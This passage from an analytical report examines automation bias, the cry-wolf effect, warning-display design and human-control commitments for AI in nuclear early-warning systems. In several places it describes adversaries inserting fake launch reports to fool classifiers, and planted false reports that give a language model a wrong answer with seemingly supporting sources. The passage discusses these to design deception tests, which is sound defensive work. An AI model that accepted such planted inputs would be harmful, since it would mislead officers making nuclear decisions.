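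Intrusions into the data path come under different rules. *War Department Issues Cyber Developmental Test & Evaluation Manual* (Jamison, 2026) reports that in March 2026 the Department of War (the Pentagon) released a manual on cyber testing during development for all its systems. If one team tests the classifier and another tests the network, each may assume that the other has dealt with an intruder who inserts a fake launch report to fool the classifier. The programme has to assign someone to test the intrusion and the fake report together.

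## How operators respond to an AI alarm

A fake that gets past every classifier still has to convince an officer. Officers can rely on a machine more than its performance justifies (automation bias) or start ignoring alarms after many false ones (the cry-wolf effect).

People have died both when operators relied too heavily on automated systems and when they rejected correct advice from them. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) cites two accidents in 2003 in which Patriot air defence missiles killed three people. The software that tracked and identified aircraft failed, and crews were used to relying on the automated settings. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) describes how the combat system of the American cruiser Vincennes correctly identified an Iranian aircraft as a civilian airliner in 1988, but the crew, under extreme stress,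 rejected the identification and shot the aircraft down. Rejecting a machine's correct advice is called algorithm aversion, and it can happen without any history of false alarms.

### The cry-wolf effect

The psychologist Shlomo Breznitz studied the cry-wolf effect in experiments published in 1984. Participants expected an electric shock, and false alarms weakened both their fear and their efforts to protect themselves. In one version, three warnings came before the shock and participants had three minutes to act. Most of those who protected themselves did so as soon as the first warning began. These experiments show that the effect exists, but the participants were students waiting for a shock, so the results are a poor guide to how strongly it would affect a trained crew.

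Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) tested conditions closer to an operator's job by interrupting people during a demanding task with alarms, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were real. About nine in ten participants roughly matched their response rate to the share of real alarms. This is a bad strategy if missing a real alarm would do great harm, because someone who answers a quarter of the alarms without knowing which are real will miss three quarters of the real ones. A missile crew that behaved this way would ignore almost all of its alarms if each had a 0.6% chance of being real.

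Field studies have produced conflicting results. Simmons and Sutter (2009) examined American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 and compared areas with different shares of false warnings. A one-standard-deviation increase in that share was associated with 12 to 29% more deaths and 14 to 32% more injuries. But Wickens and colleagues (2009) found no harmful cry-wolf effect among American air traffic controllers when they analysed 495 alerts of possible collisions, nearly half of them false. Controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but not more of the real ones, and they responded no more slowly. Controllers had often changed an aircraft's course before the alert sounded.

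The controllers could see the aircraft for themselves, whereas a family at home usually can't see whether a tornado is coming, which probably explains much of the difference. If so, the best protection against the cry-wolf effect is to let officers check an alarm against other evidence, which may help more than a modest cut in false alarms. LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) found a similar pattern among participants deciding whether to salt a town's roads against ice. Slightly fewer false alarms made no significant difference to their decisions, but adding the probability of frost improved both their decisions and their willingness to follow the advice.

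Pentagon leaders worried about the same effect in 1980. In the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), Harold Brown told President Carter that the faulty multiplexer had caused three false warnings. He said the first, on 28 May, lasted six seconds and showed one command post 2,020 missiles and another 9,000. Brown was determined that repeated false alarms should not lead anyone to ignore a real one.

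The crews' responses became smaller. On 3 June, officers called a threat assessment conference, and the bomber crews stood down after 33 minutes. Three days later, NORAD immediately declared that it had no confidence in the displays, nobody called a threat assessment conference, and the crews stood down after 17 minutes. This could be sensible learning or the beginning of a cry-wolf effect, and only a real attack in the same week could have shown which.

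The bomber crews started their engines both times because the rules required it whether or not anyone believed the alarm. Brown (1980), in *False Missile Alerts*, explained that the bombers no longer stayed in the air around the clock, so their alert status had to rise at any sign of missiles, however unlikely. A fixed rule like this ensures that crews still take a small, reversible step even as they grow more doubtful of the alarms. It also lets anyone who can fake an alarm trigger that step at will.

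### Believing the machine too readily

Horowitz and Kahn tested automation bias on 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and decided from the shape of the wings and tail whether each belonged to their own military or an enemy's. After five practice rounds, they completed ten more with a time limit of seven or ten seconds. In most of these ten rounds, an adviser gave an opinion after the participant answered, and the participant could then change the answer. Horowitz and Kahn randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI or a human analyst, whether the adviser had been extensively tested or was still in training, and whether the advice was right.

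Participants changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. When the adviser was an AI, the predicted chance of a change was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% for those with somewhat more, and 16% for those with the most. A little knowledge of AI may therefore lead people to trust it without understanding its limits. The differences are modest, though, and changing an answer was often right.

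Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 US Army cadets at West Point and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds, cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of all trials, including those with correct advice, and the public did so in 9.0%. In trials with wrong advice only, the rates were about 8% and 18% after adjusting for differences such as age, sex and practice scores.

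Both groups also reportedly rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, but this figure probably includes many people who kept their answer because they already agreed with the advice. The 516 cadet trials are close to the 524 expected if every easier round with AI advice was counted. The figure is therefore doubtful evidence that excessive distrust was much more common than excessive trust.

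The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when told that the adviser had been extensively tested (8.5% compared with 4.6%). This is reasonable if the claim is true, but in the experiment it was unrelated to whether the advice was right. A supplier's unfounded claim of testing might therefore have the same effect on officers.

Expertise reduces automation bias but does not eliminate it. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts made 560 AI-assisted estimates of the share of tumour cells in tissue samples. They changed their judgement to agree with the AI 67 times, correcting a mistake in 29 cases and replacing a right judgement with a wrong one in 38. Time pressure did not make them switch more often, but when they switched under pressure, their estimates seemed to be further off. A warning crew has even less time, and an adversary could deliberately make wrong advice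 believable.

### Advice from language models

Language models can support their advice with explanations and references, which may make wrong advice more convincing. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 physicians questions about skin diseases. The physicians first answered alone, then saw a language model's answer with its sources, judged whether the sources supported it, and could change their own answers. Over 736 decisions, their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

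That average conceals a serious weakness. When a physician was right and the model was wrong, the physician's response depended heavily on the sources:

- If none of the sources seemed to support the model's wrong answer, physicians kept their own right answer in 23 of 25 cases (92%).
- If at least one source seemed to support it, they kept their own answer in only 8 of 23 cases (35%).

The numbers are small, and Chanda and colleagues did not assign the supporting sources at random, so some of the difference may come from harder questions. The result is still a warning for any centre whose software summarises intelligence reports, because a planted false report gives the model both a wrong answer and a source that appears to support it.

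A person working with an AI does not always do better than the AI alone. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues in which clinicians diagnosed better with AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave a first or a second opinion, but did not reliably outperform the AI alone. In an earlier experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, advice from a deliberately biased AI made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations of the advice did not solve the problem.

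### Was distrust a safeguard?

In the mid-1970s, a malfunction sent about thirty Soviet command centres an order to go on combat alert. Only one, belonging to a missile division, obeyed. The others, apparently including the central command post of the Strategic Rocket Forces, recognised the order as a mistake. It was the kind of order the Soviet Union would have issued in a crisis to raise readiness, not an order to launch.

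Podvig counts this kind of scepticism among the things that reduced nuclear danger. Soviet operators knew that their equipment was unreliable and interpreted odd signals with that in mind. Petrov, for example, had spent weeks debugging the main computer before the 1983 alarm, according to Chatham House, and a dozen of the system's satellites had already failed.

Podvig's view is plausible, but the alert order shows only how the centres responded to a false order. If they would also have ignored a genuine one, their doubt did not help separate real orders from false ones. A crew's belief adds evidence only if the crew believes real alarms more often than false ones. If it believes 90% of real alarms and 10% of false ones, its belief has a likelihood ratio of 9, which raises the probability of attack in the illustrative missile example from 0.6% to about 5%. If it disbelieves 97% of all alarms,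 whether real or false, the ratio is 1 and its belief leaves the probability unchanged.

General distrust also carried little risk for the Soviet Union because it planned to absorb an attack before retaliating. If it had ignored a real warning, it would have lost some preparation time but not necessarily its ability to respond. The same distrust would be much more dangerous for a country that depended on launching before the missiles landed.

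A more reliable AI could remove the safeguard of crews' doubt. Suppose a system produces ten accidental false alarms and one deliberate one in a decade, and its crews believe one alarm in ten. On average, they will believe about 1.1 false alarms. Suppose an AI then eliminates nine of the accidental alarms but not the deliberate one, and after years of good results the crews believe nine alarms in ten. The number of false alarms falls from eleven to two, but the average number the crews believe rises from 1.1 to 1.8. The crews would also believe nine in ten alarms about real attacks instead of one in ten, so the new system may still be better overall.

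These numbers are invented, but evidence supports the direction of the change. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, who found that people made significantly more automation bias errors with aids whose accuracy was consistently high than with aids whose accuracy varied. Nobody should make a warning system worse to keep its crew alert. It is better to replace general distrust with specific checks that still work after the machine has been right for years.

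### What the operator should see

In June 1980, the boards that displayed the false missile counts also showed that the sensors had detected nothing. Brown wrote that duty officers therefore knew from the start that the alarm was probably false. An AI display also needs to show what the sensors detected, along with some new features. The examples below are invented.

| What the display shows | Example | Mistake it helps to prevent |
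|---|---|---|
| Each sensor's verdict | Infrared: launch detected. Radar: working, covering the area, nothing yet. | Treating a single fused score as agreement between sensors |
| What should happen next | If the launch is real, radar should detect a warhead within four minutes. | Taking early silence as evidence against an attack |
| The reason for an abstention | The plume is brighter than any in the training data. | Reading "no decision" as "harmless" or as a fault |
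| The score's track record | Of the last 40 events with this score, 31 were launches. None was an attack. | Confusing a confident launch report with a confident attack report |
| Time left for each decision | Engines: two minutes. Next conference: six minutes. | Rushing every decision to meet the earliest deadline |

The display should show a separate deadline for each possible response, so operators can see which steps can wait for more evidence. Showing only a countdown to impact makes every choice seem equally urgent. If a reversible step would gain time, the display should show how much.

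More explanation is not necessarily better. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) notes that a language model's fluent explanations make its advice seem more credible, and the physicians' mistakes suggest that references can do the same. A 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that the most effective designs encourage people to verify the output independently. When the system abstains, it should therefore give a reason an officer can check, such as the brightness of the plume, and keep the raw measurement one click away.

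Disagreeing with the AI should also take no more work than agreeing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed an AI's suggested labels and were less likely to correct its mistakes when doing so took extra effort. If an officer can accept an alarm with one button but must fill in a form to reject it, the design favours accepting false alarms. For a step as serious as calling a senior conference, the system could require the officer to record one piece of evidence for either choice.

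### Scoring the officer and the software together

Testers can include officers in a deception test by running the same fakes and simulated attacks in a training centre under three arrangements: the software alone, officers with the sensor data alone, and officers with both. For each case, the crews who see the software's advice should be different from those who don't, but similar in experience, so that nobody remembers the answer.

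Chanda and colleagues measured how often physicians adopted the machine's right answer when their own was wrong (about 64%) and how often they kept their own right answer when the machine was wrong (about 65%). Both rates should be close to 100%, and both also suit a warning centre. Reporting them separately prevents a large gain on easy cases from hiding a sharp drop on deceptive ones.

The most important cases are the fakes that have already fooled the software. Suppose adaptive attackers fool it in 9% of attempts, as they did with System C in the sample test, and officers who see only the sensor data believe 30% of those fakes. If the software's advice did not influence officers, the whole system would fail in 2.7% of attempts (0.09 × 0.30). But if officers who see the advice believe 85% of the fakes, the system fails in 7.7% of attempts. Officers then stop only 15% of the fakes that reach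 them, instead of 70%, and the difference measures the harm done by automation bias.

Tests also need scenarios in which an attack is real and the software fails to report it. In a warning centre, a launch might show clearly on one sensor feed and an officer might do nothing because the AI has raised no alarm. Kahn and colleagues point out that their experiment could not measure this kind of error, because participants could revise an answer only after receiving advice.

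The cry-wolf effect takes longer to measure. One group of crews could work for several weeks with few false alarms and another with many. Both groups would then face the same simulated attack, and testers would compare how many crews responded and how quickly. Each crew counts as roughly one independent trial, so a test with ten crews can detect only a large effect.

### Commitments to human control

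In Peru in November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to keep human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their political statement did not define human control or provide a way to verify it.

American policy goes somewhat further than the statement by Biden and Xi, which did not mention warning. Hays quotes section 1638 of the defence authorisation act for 2025, under which AI should not compromise "the integrity of nuclear safeguards", including the principle that carrying out a president's decision requires positive human action. General Cotton promised to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to "informing and executing" that decision, and "informing" could include warning.

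By late 2026, the 2024 statement had not led to a formal agreement. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) observes that governments find it fairly easy to disavow a launch decided by an algorithm but have not formally committed to renouncing one. The last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic forces expired in February 2026, and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty's review conference ended in May without consensus.

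The Hitavada's *Urge China to keep humans over AI in nukes, say US lawmakers* (2026) reports that in September two members of Congress, Ted Lieu and Ed Markey, urged President Trump to get Xi to commit to human control of nuclear launches. They evidently did not think the 2024 statement had settled the matter. Later that month, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The channel could help one government quickly ask the other whether an alarm is real, though a denial would not prove much.

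On 20 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced that Trump and Xi had agreed in Shenzhen that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). This is broader than the 2024 statement because it covers all military decisions, but "involved" is weaker than "in control". Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how the agreement will work.

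These promises don't cover how the warning is formed. A president with full authority over a launch may still depend on software for nearly everything known about the attack. By the time the warning arrives, the software may already have filtered out some tracks before anyone saw them, merged conflicting readings from two sensors into one score, and used up some of the minutes available for checking. If it wrongly dismisses a real missile, there may be no human decision, while a false alarm leaves a person to decide on false evidence with only a few minutes to find the error.

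The nearest existing commitment on this point is the 2023 Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI, which nearly 60 countries had endorsed by October 2024. It urges governments to train personnel to understand what their systems can and cannot do, partly to reduce automation bias. In a more specific commitment for nuclear warning, governments could promise that officers will always have access to each sensor's separate result, that no AI output will count as confirmation of itself, and that deception tests will include the crews.

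No government would let a rival inspect its warning software to verify such promises. But Perry World House points out that AI's commercial origins have made some standards and testing practices public, so an agreement could refer to them without exposing secret programmes. Two governments could, for instance, adopt the same published method for testing officers and software together while keeping their results secret. Each would still have a reason to find out how well its own crews had done.
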